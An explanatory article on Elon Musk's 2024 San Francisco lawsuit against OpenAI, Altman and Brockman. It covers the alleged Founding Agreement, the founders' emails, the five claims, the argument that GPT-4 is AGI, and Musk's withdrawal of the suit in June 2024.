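# Musk v. OpenAI: the February 2024 lawsuit over OpenAI's founding promises

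## OpenAI's founding and the course of the lawsuit, 2015 to June 2024

On 29 February 2024 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, sued OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company he had co-founded in 2015, in San Francisco Superior Court. He had left its board in 2018. He also sued his co-founders Sam Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) centres on what he called the "Founding Agreement", a promise he says the two men made in 2015. According to Musk, they promised that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity, and that it would make its technology open-source unless safety weighed against it. AGI means AI with human-like ability across a wide range of tasks. OpenAI denies that any such agreement exists.

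Musk withdrew this first suit, filed in state court, on 11 June 2024, one day before a hearing, and no judge ruled on its merits. He filed a second suit in federal court on 5 August 2024. That suit ended in May 2026 with a finding that he had sued too late, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

### From nonprofit lab to Microsoft's partner

The idea for OpenAI grew out of worry about Google, which in 2014 had bought DeepMind, then one of the leading AI research groups. Musk regarded AGI as perhaps the greatest threat facing humanity and did not want a closed, profit-seeking company to build it first. By his account, Altman came to him in 2015 with a proposal for a nonprofit lab that would try to catch up with Google. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that backs start-ups. The nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., was incorporated in Delaware on 8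 December 2015. The founders announced it three days later, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Brockman as chief technology officer, and described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ilya Sutskever left Google to become chief scientist after a call from Musk that Musk says decided the matter.

The lab soon needed more money than its founders had planned for. In a blog post published five days after Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) wrote that by early 2017 its leaders expected AGI to take billions of dollars a year in computing power, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. They began to discuss a for-profit structure, and the two sides give very different accounts of who wanted what. On 21 February 2018 Musk stepped down as co-chair. His complaint gives no reason for his departure. OpenAI says he had failed to get control of the planned company, put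 the lab's chance of success at zero and meant to build a competitor inside Tesla.

Musk kept donating to OpenAI, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever kept sending him updates, through the restructuring that later became his main grievance. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI, Inc. announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI, L.P., which could take money from investors. The nonprofit kept control through a general partner that it wholly owned. OpenAI warned prospective investors that the mission took precedence over any duty to make a profit, and that they would be wise to view their stake "in the spirit of a donation". Musk quotes his own response, which asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new arm. He gave the nonprofit another $3.48 million in 2019.

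Microsoft's role later became contentious. On 22 September 2020 OpenAI announced an exclusive license to Microsoft for GPT-3, a language model that produces text after training on a very large body of it. The license covered only technology short of AGI (the "AGI exclusion"), and the nonprofit's board, not Microsoft, would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. For this purpose OpenAI defined AGI more narrowly than Musk did, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Musk dates his last contribution to 14 September 2020, eight days before the announcement.

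Three events in 2023 may have turned an old disagreement into a lawsuit. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and this time kept the design secret. In July Musk founded his own AI company, xAI. On 17 November the board of OpenAI, Inc. dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later. Three directors, including Sutskever, left the board, two new directors with backgrounds in business and economics joined, and Microsoft gained an observer seat. Because the board had the power to declare that AGI had arrived, its membership could directly affect how long Microsoft's license lasted.

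### How much Musk gave

Musk said he contributed more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020. He listed over $15 million for 2016, nearly $20 million for 2017, about $3.5 million for 2018 and $3.48 million for 2019. These add up to roughly $42 million, so the difference is presumably due to contributions in 2020 or rounding. On top of this, he paid the rent on the lab's first offices, in San Francisco's Pioneer Building, through one of his companies.

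OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk, which agrees with his figure, and more than $90 million from other donors. By those numbers, he gave a little under a third of the total. Musk claimed in the complaint that he contributed "a majority of its funding in its first several years", and both statements can be true if the other donors' money mostly came later. The total was well short of the $1 billion commitment that, according to OpenAI, Musk had wanted the founders to announce at the start.

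The figure used at the 2026 trial of the federal suit was lower still, at $38 million. Neither of the 2024 accounts explains the gap.

### The case in San Francisco

Musk brought five claims against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI, Inc. and seven related companies. Microsoft was not a defendant. The first claim was breach of contract. The second was promissory estoppel, a fallback for someone who cannot prove a full contract. Under it, a court may enforce a promise if the person who received it reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. Musk also alleged that the defendants had breached a fiduciary duty to him to use his donations for the purpose for which he gave them, and that they had engaged in unfair competition under California law. The last claim was for an accounting, which would have required OpenAI to show what it had done with donated money.

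Damages were low on Musk's list of demands, and he promised to give any he won to charity. He asked first for specific performance, a court order to do what a contract promised rather than pay for breaking it. One order would have required OpenAI to keep making its research and technology available to the public. Another would have barred the defendants from using the nonprofit's assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or any other particular person or company. Such orders interfere with a business much more than having to pay $44 million does, and OpenAI relied on this in its first move in court.

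On 5 March, OpenAI published the founders' emails, which Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, reported as evidence of Musk's support for a for-profit company. On 6 March, the defendants asked the court to classify the case as "complex", a label California's court rules reserve for cases needing "exceptional judicial management". In San Francisco, a single judge handles such cases from start to finish. Altman and Brockman (2024), in *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation*, gave three grounds. They expected long legal argument before any trial. They also expected fights over discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents, because Musk now ran a competitor and would, they said, use the suit to get at OpenAI's proprietary records and technology. Finally, they argued that if Musk won, a judge would have to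 keep supervising the company after the judgment.

The same lawyers were calling the suit frivolous, which is a little odd if they also thought it unusually demanding. Musk opposed the request. Jason Lohr, a San Francisco lawyer with no stated part in the case, offered a tactical explanation in Gazetteer SF's *Elon vs. OpenAI*. He said Musk wanted to argue broad themes, while OpenAI wanted to drag the dispute into details. That seems plausible, though it is one outsider's reading.

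OpenAI then asked the court to dismiss the case. By 8 April, the date of Law360's *'Make Believe' Can't Form Basis Of Lawsuit, OpenAI Says* (2024), it had sought a demurrer, a California procedure for dismissing a complaint whose facts, even if true, do not amount to a valid legal claim. OpenAI argued that Musk had not shown any contract to enforce. The judge does not weigh evidence when ruling on a demurrer. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site whose reporter had practised law for more than 35 years, described it as a relatively low hurdle for a plaintiff, since the court must accept the plaintiff's version of the facts unless it consists of unsupported conclusions.

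OpenAI also filed a motion to strike, which asks the court to remove parts of a complaint. It targeted, among other things, Musk's request for a ruling on whether OpenAI's technology already amounted to AGI. Even if the demurrer had failed, this motion might have removed the demands that OpenAI had most reason to fear.

In an April filing, Musk objected that OpenAI was trying to "advance arguments that are based on disputed facts" (Scarcella, 2024, *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI*). A demurrer cannot rest on disputed facts. If OpenAI needed its own version of events to win, it would have to wait for a later stage, when both sides could put in evidence.

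On 18 April the court granted the complex designation and assigned the case to Judge Ethan Schulman, one of two judges in San Francisco who handled such cases. Local News Matters reported that the defendants had opposed the designation, but their application shows that they had asked for it. Schulman had earlier found that Uber and Lyft broke state law by classing their drivers as independent contractors. Lohr called him "sharp, pragmatic, and thorough" and thought Musk would probably survive the attempt to have the case dismissed. As an immediate result of the designation, the court postponed the hearing on dismissal from the spring to the summer.

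Schulman never held it. On 3 May, the last of the 15 days California law allowed after the order, Musk's lawyers filed a peremptory challenge, a motion that lets a party have a judge replaced without proving bias. In *Plaintiff Elon Musk's Motion for Peremptory Challenge to Judge Ethan P. Schulman* (2024), one of them, Iian Jablon, swore that Schulman was prejudiced against Musk, his attorneys or their interests, but gave no details. Schulman stepped aside on a Monday, probably 6 May. Local News Matters' *Judge assigned to handle Musk AI litigation abruptly disqualifies himself* treated this as a surprise, while Robins-Early (2024), in *Elon Musk abruptly withdraws lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI*, wrote that the challenge had forced the judge out. Neither Robins-Early nor Scarcella named his successor in their reports on the end of the case.

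### The withdrawal

Musk had the judge changed but dropped the case before hearing from the new one. On Tuesday 11 June, his lawyers filed a four-page pre-printed form dismissing the whole case. Robins-Early found no earlier sign that he meant to drop it.

The dismissal was without prejudice, so Musk could file again in the same court or another. He gave no reason for it. The lawyers did not disclose whether the two sides had reached a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024), and neither side immediately answered reporters' questions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can investigate whether charities keep to their stated purposes, but court records showed no attempt by him to get involved in the suit. With the suit dismissed, nobody was asking the San Francisco court to decide whether OpenAI had kept to its charter.

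A hearing was scheduled for the next day, 12 June, and accounts of it differ. Scarcella, Robins-Early, Local News Matters and Bloomberg Law's *Musk Drops Suit Accusing OpenAI of Marring Founding Mission* (2024) all report that a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request for dismissal. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, called it a "status hearing", a routine session on where a case stands, and reported that neither Musk nor anyone representing him attended. Both descriptions may be accurate, because once Musk had dismissed his suit there was no complaint left for OpenAI to challenge, and a session planned for argument would have become a formality. That is an inference, and only the court's calendar could confirm it. Most of the reports indicate that Musk withdrew the day before a hearing that could have ended his case.

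This timing suggests that Musk dropped the suit because he expected to lose. According to the Associated Press, most legal experts had thought his claims unlikely to succeed. By withdrawing before the motion was argued, he avoided the risk of an adverse ruling and kept the right to sue again. But Lohr, who had looked at the same motion in the spring, expected Musk to get past it, and the low bar for surviving a demurrer favoured him. Fear of defeat may be the most likely reason, but it has not been established.

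Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, had suggested a commercial motive for the suit. He claimed no inside knowledge of Musk's strategy, but thought the case might help Musk raise money for xAI, which was behind OpenAI and stood to gain from anything that slowed its rival down. xAI did raise $6 billion in May 2024, at a valuation of $24 billion. The suit may have served its purpose by then, but that is speculation, and Lemley, who spoke before Musk withdrew the suit, did not argue it.

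Musk's next steps show that he had not given up. Within eight weeks he had changed lawyers and sued again in federal court, and Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward* records that he added Microsoft as a defendant and eventually widened the case to 26 claims. He may already have been planning a larger suit in a different court when his lawyers filed the form in June, or he may have decided on it afterwards.

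## Musk's case: a broken founding agreement and GPT-4 as AGI

Most of the 148 numbered paragraphs in the complaint, which Musk withdrew in June 2024, depend on paragraph 24. There Musk says the Founding Agreement had two parts. The lab would be a nonprofit working for humanity and would not develop AGI for a company seeking to maximize its shareholders' profits. It would also be open-source and would not keep its technology secret for commercial reasons.

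The open-source half of the agreement makes an exception for safety, so OpenAI could withhold a dangerous model but not a merely valuable one. Musk therefore has to show both that OpenAI kept GPT-4 closed and why. In paragraph 30 of the complaint, he alleges "on information and belief" that the secrecy is mainly for commercial reasons. Lawyers use that phrase for an allegation that the plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

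### A contract without a signed document

Musk does not produce a signed document called the Founding Agreement, but he may not need one. Courts enforce contracts made in conversation or by email if the terms are clear enough and each side gave something in exchange.

Musk's account begins on 25 May 2015, when Altman emailed him to suggest that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Some sort of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-style pay if the project worked. Musk thought it "probably worth a conversation". On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan, which Musk quotes in paragraph 51. The lab would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

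That exchange looks like an offer and an acceptance, which makes it the most useful document Musk has. It supports the nonprofit half of paragraph 24 better than the open-source half. In a line Musk does not quote, Altman's email also proposed that the founders keep discussing which work to open-source, which suggests they had not yet agreed on that question.

Musk still had doubts about the structure that autumn. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces an email of 20 November 2015 in which he told Altman it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary for-profit company). The same month, Brockman wrote to Musk that he hoped to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", and Musk said he would commit funding. If there was a bargain over a nonprofit, it was probably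 made in the last weeks of 2015 rather than in June.

The certificate of incorporation followed on 8 December. Musk calls it a written record of the Founding Agreement (paragraphs 25 and 56 of the complaint). It has a legal weight that the emails lack, because it binds the corporation. Article three gives OpenAI, Inc. a charitable purpose and rules out private gain. Article five makes its property "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose. No income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any private person, and if the corporation closes, any remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government.

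The certificate is much weaker on openness than paragraph 24. The corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but the text does not specify when that is. The certificate mentions neither AGI nor Musk, and its only signer was an incorporator named Jonathan Levy. Altman and Brockman answered that the documents "on their face show no promises to Musk", which is hard to dispute if the certificate is read alone. Musk's best reply is that the papers should be read together, because the certificate sets out the purpose and the emails show that Altman and Brockman had promised it to him.

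A contract also needs consideration, meaning something of value that each side gives in exchange. Musk points to his donations, his advice on research and his recruiting. On the day of the public launch, he called recruiting his "absolute top priority 24/7". When Google's DeepMind made large counter-offers in early 2016, he told Altman and Brockman to "go higher" and funded the higher offers. In paragraph 58, he argues that OpenAI would very likely never have got started without these contributions. But people regularly give money and time to charities without making a contract, so Musk has to show that he gave his in return for a promise.

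OpenAI's early releases support Musk's claim of a founding agreement. In 2018 OpenAI released the code and the trained model for the first GPT. In 2019 it released the full version of GPT-2, even though it had found that people could adapt the model for misuse and that its text was hard to detect. For GPT-3, it published a detailed paper. Musk presents this record in paragraphs 79 to 83 of the complaint as OpenAI doing what the founders had agreed. But a lab might also publish to attract researchers, without having promised anyone it would.

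### The ultimatum of 2017

His clearest evidence of an exchange comes from September 2017. As Musk tells it in paragraphs 63 and 64 of the complaint, Brockman and others suggested turning the nonprofit into a for-profit corporation. After several weeks of messages, he told them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding the lab until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool giving free money to a start-up. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman and Sutskever also told him they would keep it and spend the next year raising money for the nonprofit. After receiving these assurances, Musk continued donating.

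Emails that OpenAI published in December 2024 show that Musk had himself spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit before his ultimatum. According to OpenAI, he wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. He sent the ultimatum nine minutes after Sutskever and Brockman emailed him their fear that he would end up with absolute control over AGI. He then added that he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

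Musk had failed to get a for-profit on his own terms, but the others could still have promised him afterwards that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. However, Altman's reply expressed enthusiasm, not a commitment, and the plan from Brockman and Sutskever covered one year. The partnership that became the for-profit arm dates from 19 September 2018, almost exactly a year later.

### Three alleged breaches

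Musk puts all the breaches in 2023 or later, and in paragraph 125 he lists three:

- OpenAI licensed GPT-4 exclusively to Microsoft, after agreeing to develop AGI for humanity and not for a company's private gain.
- It kept GPT-4's architecture, hardware, training method and training computation secret. It also put the model behind a paywall, charging users per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word).
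- It let Microsoft occupy a seat on the nonprofit's board and influence what the lab released and whether it declared AGI.

The board allegation is overstated. In paragraphs 110 and 111 Musk himself describes an observer seat, which normally lets its holder attend meetings but not vote.

The list does not include the for-profit subsidiary of 2019. In paragraph 76 Musk accepts that OpenAI first set it up to fund the nonprofit's mission, and in paragraph 69 he treats the 2020 license to Microsoft as consistent with the Founding Agreement because it excluded AGI. This position explains why he kept donating after OpenAI announced the subsidiary, and it keeps his grievance recent. But if OpenAI could license GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft without breaking the agreement, Musk has to explain what was different about GPT-4. His answers are the secrecy around GPT-4 and the claim that it was AGI.

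### The argument that GPT-4 is AGI

The argument has four steps:

1. Microsoft's license covers only technology short of AGI.
2. GPT-4 is AGI, so Microsoft has no right to it.
3. The nonprofit's board is supposed to decide when OpenAI has reached AGI, but Altman and Microsoft replaced most of its members in November 2023, and the new board has every reason never to do so.
4. A court must therefore decide instead.

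Musk's claim that Microsoft's license excluded AGI is well supported, since he quotes OpenAI's own website, but the scope of the exclusion is less clear. The passage he quotes excludes only AGI, so Microsoft would lose GPT-4 if it qualified but keep GPT-3. *Sam Altman is ‘perverting’ OpenAI’s mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit* (Chan, Beaty and O'Brien, 2024) reported that OpenAI had said the whole license would expire once it achieved AGI. Under either version, a finding that GPT-4 was AGI would have been very costly for Microsoft, which had already built the model into its Office software.

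Musk first cites exam results to support his claim that GPT-4 is AGI. GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam for lawyers and in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for entry to graduate school. It scored 77% on an advanced exam for sommeliers. The range of subjects matters because his definition of AGI, in paragraph 17, depends on breadth. In paragraph 86 he comes closer to OpenAI's stricter definition, saying that GPT-4 beats humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". OpenAI's definition requires a highly autonomous system that beats humans at most such work.

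His better evidence comes from Microsoft. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long analysis of GPT-4, Microsoft researchers wrote that the model could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, at a level "strikingly close to human-level performance". They thought one could reasonably view it as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of an AGI system. The paper is strong evidence because Microsoft's license depended on GPT-4 not being AGI, so its own staff had little reason to exaggerate in this direction, at least as far as the license was concerned. But Musk needs GPT-4 to be AGI, and the researchers called it incomplete. He includes their qualification each time he uses the sentence, but his argument doesn't account for it.

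In paragraph 97, Musk says that OpenAI's old board deliberately included academics and policy experts, most of them with no financial stake in the company, so that it would put humanity's interests before money. He alleges that Altman picked the new directors and that they knew much less about AI. He also alleges that Microsoft had great leverage over them because it had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion and supplied the computing on which OpenAI ran. He argues that this board will indefinitely put off finding that OpenAI has reached AGI, and he compares AGI to "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, which is always a day away.

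Whether or not GPT-4 is AGI, OpenAI's board had a conflict of interest, because it decided when Microsoft's valuable license ended while OpenAI needed Microsoft's money. But the timing is awkward for Musk's case. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the old board, which he praises, had eight months to declare it AGI and did not.

Musk had a weak basis for asking a judge to decide whether GPT-4 is AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft had left that decision to OpenAI's board, and Musk was not a party to their license. He also had not sued Microsoft, which stood to lose its rights to GPT-4. Courts do sometimes step in when someone uses a contractual power in bad faith, but usually because another party to the contract has complained. Musk cites no rule that would let a donor ask a court to step in.

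The deal changed in October 2025, and an independent expert panel must now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. This protects Microsoft from a premature declaration. It does not address Musk's fear that OpenAI would never declare AGI, because the panel cannot make OpenAI issue a declaration.

### Q*

Musk also asked for a ruling on Q* (pronounced "Q star"), an OpenAI project that he said was an even stronger candidate for AGI. His information about Q* came from the press. In paragraph 92 he concedes that "it is not clear what Q* is" and says that it "may now or in the future be" part of a clearer example of AGI. In paragraph 98 he adds, on information and belief, that Altman was dismissed partly because of a breakthrough towards AGI.

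The reporting on Q* was thin. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, cited two unnamed people who said several OpenAI researchers had written to the board to warn of a powerful discovery. Reuters had not been able to see the letter. Fortune (2023) described an internal OpenAI email that acknowledged the project, and reported that some staff thought Q* might be a breakthrough. The only specific ability reported was that Q* could do well on basic mathematical tests. A plaintiff may make an allegation on so little evidence and hope to find more once the other side has to hand over documents, but no court could have ruled on Q* from what Musk had in February 2024.

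### The five claims

For breach of contract, Musk would have to prove that a contract existed, that he kept his side of it, that the defendants broke theirs and that this harmed him. Lawyers who commented in the first days disagreed about his chances. In Bloomberg's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* (2024), Larry Hamermesh, a retired University of Pennsylvania law professor, said that Musk could sue because he was a party to the founding agreement. This argument depends on there being an agreement, which OpenAI denies. Andrew Stoltmann, a securities lawyer who teaches at Northwestern, called Musk's case "an extraordinarily hard claim legally to make", because such promises are often illusory, meaning that they leave the person who makes them free to do nothing. The phrases "seek to" and "when applicable" in the certificate have this weakness.

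Musk sued every defendant for breaking the same contract, but most of the companies among them did not exist in 2015. OpenAI Holdings, for example, dates from March 2023. He would also have needed to explain how each of these newer companies came to owe him anything.

Promissory estoppel is Musk's fallback claim. He would have to show that there was a clear promise, that he reasonably relied on it to his detriment, and that only enforcing it would prevent injustice. He would not have to show that he gave his money in exchange for the promise, which is why plaintiffs plead this claim alongside breach of contract. If the court decides that his millions were gifts, the contract claim fails, but promissory estoppel can survive as long as there was a clear promise. In paragraph 132, Musk asks for at least the return of the contributions he says the defendants misused, if the court will not enforce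 the promises.

The claim for breach of fiduciary duty does not require a private deal. Under section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code, a charity that accepts donations must use them for the purpose for which it sought them, a duty known as a charitable trust. On substance, this may be Musk's most natural claim, since OpenAI, Inc. took his money for a stated charitable purpose, but he may not be the right person to bring it. Dana Brakman Reiser of Brooklyn Law School told Chan and colleagues that in general only other directors or an attorney general could bring such a suit, and that it would be "very worrisome" if every donor could. She did consider the capture of nonprofits for profit a real concern. Musk had left the board in 2018, and the corporation has no members under its certificate, so he could not sue as a director or a member.

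Under California's unfair competition law, a plaintiff must show that he lost money or property because of an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Musk alleges that the defendants solicited donations by misrepresenting how they would use them. This allegation fits poorly with the rest of his account, because he stopped donating in September 2020 and dates the betrayal to 2023. Even if the defendants broke their promises in 2023, they may have meant them when they made them.

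An accounting is mostly a way to get information. Musk would need to show that he had a relationship that entitled him to one, and that he could not work out what had happened to the money without OpenAI's books. He had some grounds for suspicion. In paragraph 118 of the complaint, he cites a January 2024 *WIRED* investigation, which found that OpenAI had stopped giving the public access to governing documents and financial statements that it had long said anyone could see. He also mentions OpenAI's 2019 letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from a start-up in which Altman had invested heavily.

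### What he asked the court to do

Besides the orders to keep OpenAI's research public and its assets out of private hands, Musk wanted the court to declare that GPT-4 is AGI and falls outside Microsoft's license. He wanted the same declaration for Q* or OpenAI's other next-generation language models, including those still in development.

He also asked for restitution of any money the defendants had received through the alleged unfair practices, and for legal fees under a statute meant for lawsuits that benefit the public. He promised to give any compensatory and punitive damages to charity, but did not extend that promise to the restitution. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, told Chan and colleagues that the claims were unlikely to succeed, and thought Musk was partly trying to establish his own place in the history of AI.

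### Donations as cheap investment

In paragraphs 113 and 114 of the complaint, Musk argues that if the courts allow what OpenAI did, clever investors will stop founding companies in the ordinary way. Instead, he says, they will found a nonprofit, pay for the risky early research with tax-deductible donations, and move the results into a for-profit company once the technology works.

Musk gives the example of a donor who gives $1 to a charity and gets about 50 cents back in lower state and federal income taxes, so the gift costs 50 cents. An ordinary investor who puts $1 into a company gets no such deduction. If both receive the same share of the profits, and the venture pays back $10 for every dollar invested, the investor makes ten times his money and the donor makes twenty times. Musk likens this to a basketball game in which one team's baskets count double. He argues that the public covers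 the difference through lost taxes, and that honest start-ups must copy the scheme or fall behind.

The 50-cent figure is about right for a Californian in the top tax brackets, but the rest of the example does not match what happened at OpenAI. Musk got no shares for his donations, and OpenAI says it offered him equity several times and he declined. American tax law also does not let donors deduct the part of a gift that buys them something, so a donor who received shares would lose much of the advantage.

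A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. Donors, with help from taxpayers, paid for OpenAI's early research, and others, above all Microsoft, were in a position to profit from the results. Musk illustrates this better in paragraph 122, where he imagines a charity that raises money to protect the Amazon rainforest and then creates a logging company, which uses the fruits of the donations to clear the trees. Those donors have good reason to be angry, even though none of them made any money.

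## OpenAI's case: the founders' emails and the request to dismiss

OpenAI first answered the lawsuit in messages to its staff. On 1 March 2024, the day after Musk sued, Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI ‘categorically disagrees’ with Elon Musk’s lawsuit against it* that the company suspected him of having "regrets". According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI leadership rejects Elon Musk lawsuit*, executives' memos rebutted his main claims point by point, perhaps partly to calm staff.

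OpenAI responded publicly on 5 March with a blog post signed by co-founders Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November and then changed his mind, and Metz and Ghaffary described the post as his return to public view. He had also written one of the four emails in the post, and by signing he endorsed OpenAI's reading of it.

### Money, control and Tesla

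The earliest email dates from 22 November 2015, when the founders were drafting their launch announcement. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman that this would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

Musk gave less than $45 million. In the federal suit, OpenAI (2025) called the pledge "never satisfied—not even close". But Musk set no deadline in the email, and in the launch announcement the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the billion over the next few years. The pledge was also for donations to a nonprofit, so it isn't evidence that he wanted a for-profit company. The argument is also awkward for OpenAI, which treats Musk's informal email as a commitment while denying that Altman's informal emails committed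 anyone to anything.

The post's account of 2017 was more damaging. OpenAI wrote that the founders, including Musk, decided late that year to create a for-profit company. By its account, Musk wanted majority equity and "initial board control", and wanted to be chief executive. The others refused because they thought giving one person absolute control would betray the mission. Musk withheld funding during the talks, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

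None of the four emails dates from 2017, so in March 2024 readers had only the founders' word for all this. Messages released later support much of it. On 13 September 2017 Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would "change quickly" and that on a board of 16 he would have about a quarter of the influence. The post's phrase "initial board control" is therefore accurate, but its claim elsewhere that he wanted "full control" leaves out his plan to give some of it up, though the others doubted that he would.

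After those talks failed, Musk turned to Tesla. On 1 February 2018 he forwarded Sutskever and Brockman an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Entrepreneur's *Open AI Fires Back at Elon Musk By Publishing His Private Emails* credited the phrase to Musk, but Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, wrote it. Karpathy thought that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete with Google, and that building its own product would distract it from research. He thought that with OpenAI's help, Tesla might have self-driving cars within two or three years and could use the sales to pay for AI research on the necessary scale.

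Musk wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right" and that no other path could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". The plan was optimistic because Tesla itself had serious money troubles in 2018 over the launch of its Model 3, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI continues to litigate in court of public opinion* (2024) pointed out.

Of the four emails, this one hurts Musk most on the question of the nonprofit. Paragraph 22 of his complaint says that AGI is especially dangerous in the hands of "a closed, for-profit company like Google", yet he wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, a for-profit company with shareholders. But the others refused, and a failed proposal to change a deal does not normally release the other side from it, so the email mainly damages his credibility. It might also have counted against him when a judge considered specific performance, which courts can refuse to a plaintiff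 who has behaved unfairly in the same matter.

The last email is from 26 December 2018, ten months after Musk left the board. He put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless there was "a dramatic change in execution and resources". Several hundred million dollars would not be enough, he wrote: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In its post, OpenAI dates the 0% estimate to his departure in February and omits the condition. He may have said it then too, but of the four emails, only the December one gives that figure.

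Musk clearly knew that OpenAI needed far more money than it was getting from donors, but he did not mention investors, a for-profit company or Microsoft in this email. OpenAI says that when he left, he told the team he supported them in finding their own path to raising billions, but its post includes no document showing this. The emails therefore don't fully support the headline on Metz and Ghaffary's report, which said they showed Musk "backed its plans to become a for-profit business". That claim rests mostly on the founders' account of what happened in 2017.

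Even if OpenAI's account is right, agreeing to a for-profit company in 2017 is different from agreeing to the OpenAI of 2023. Musk would have controlled the 2017 company, whereas he says Microsoft had a 49% stake in the for-profit arm by the end of 2023. Musk also accepts the for-profit arm in its original form in his complaint, so OpenAI spends much of its post answering a charge he had not made. The 2017 talks do weaken his claim to have acted on principle, since they suggest he would have accepted a for-profit OpenAI as long as he was in charge at the start.

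### What "open" meant

Chat GPT Is Eating the World called a one-word email perhaps the biggest "smoking gun" in the post. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is redacted emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. The sender also warned that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe, and linked to an essay explaining why. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

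Sutskever's reply concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system very quickly improves far beyond human ability. If a safe system is also harder to build than an unsafe one, a careful lab needs more time than a careless one. If the careful lab published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough computing power could use its research, skip the safety work and finish first. Others might notice and respond if progress were slow, but in a hard takeoff they would probably not have time.

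Ilya Sutskever concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the lab got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI quoted this in the main text of its post but left out the bracketed remark that followed, in which Sutskever said that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". The remark helps neither side much. It makes OpenAI's early releases, which Musk presents as the founders keeping their agreement, look more like a way to attract staff. But it also suggests that OpenAI was advertising an openness it privately expected to end. The founders had said in the launch announcement that researchers would be "strongly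 encouraged to publish" and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world.

OpenAI concluded that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The email supports that, but it doesn't answer his complaint. The Founding Agreement, as Musk describes it, already allows OpenAI to keep technology secret for safety, and Sutskever argued for secrecy on those grounds, to keep research from a careless builder. Musk alleges that OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret so that Microsoft could make money from it, and agreeing to secrecy for safety doesn't imply agreeing to it for a business partner's profit. OpenAI's post did not explain why GPT-4's design was secret.

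The charter OpenAI published in April 2018 has the same limitation as evidence. OpenAI wrote in it that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. Musk received a draft, and he quotes from it in paragraph 66 of the complaint without mentioning that line. He should have known that OpenAI might become less open, but the reason it gave him was again safety.

Sutskever's definition of "open" gives OpenAI a better argument. If the word means only that everyone should benefit from the results, OpenAI is open because people can use what it makes, and it doesn't need a safety reason to keep its methods secret. The post leans toward this argument when it lists uses of OpenAI's products. Albania was using them to speed up its entry into the European Union, and a Rhode Island healthcare provider had simplified its surgical consent forms from a college reading level to a sixth-grade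 one. Musk's one-word reply, "Yup", may have meant that he accepted Sutskever's definition, or only that he agreed the lab should share less as AI came closer.

Karpathy's email may be stronger evidence on this question than Musk's "Yup", although OpenAI did not use it that way. He warned that a lab that did its research in the open but could not compete with Google might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. That is a competitive reason for secrecy, and Musk called the email "exactly right", though he may have meant only its conclusion about Tesla.

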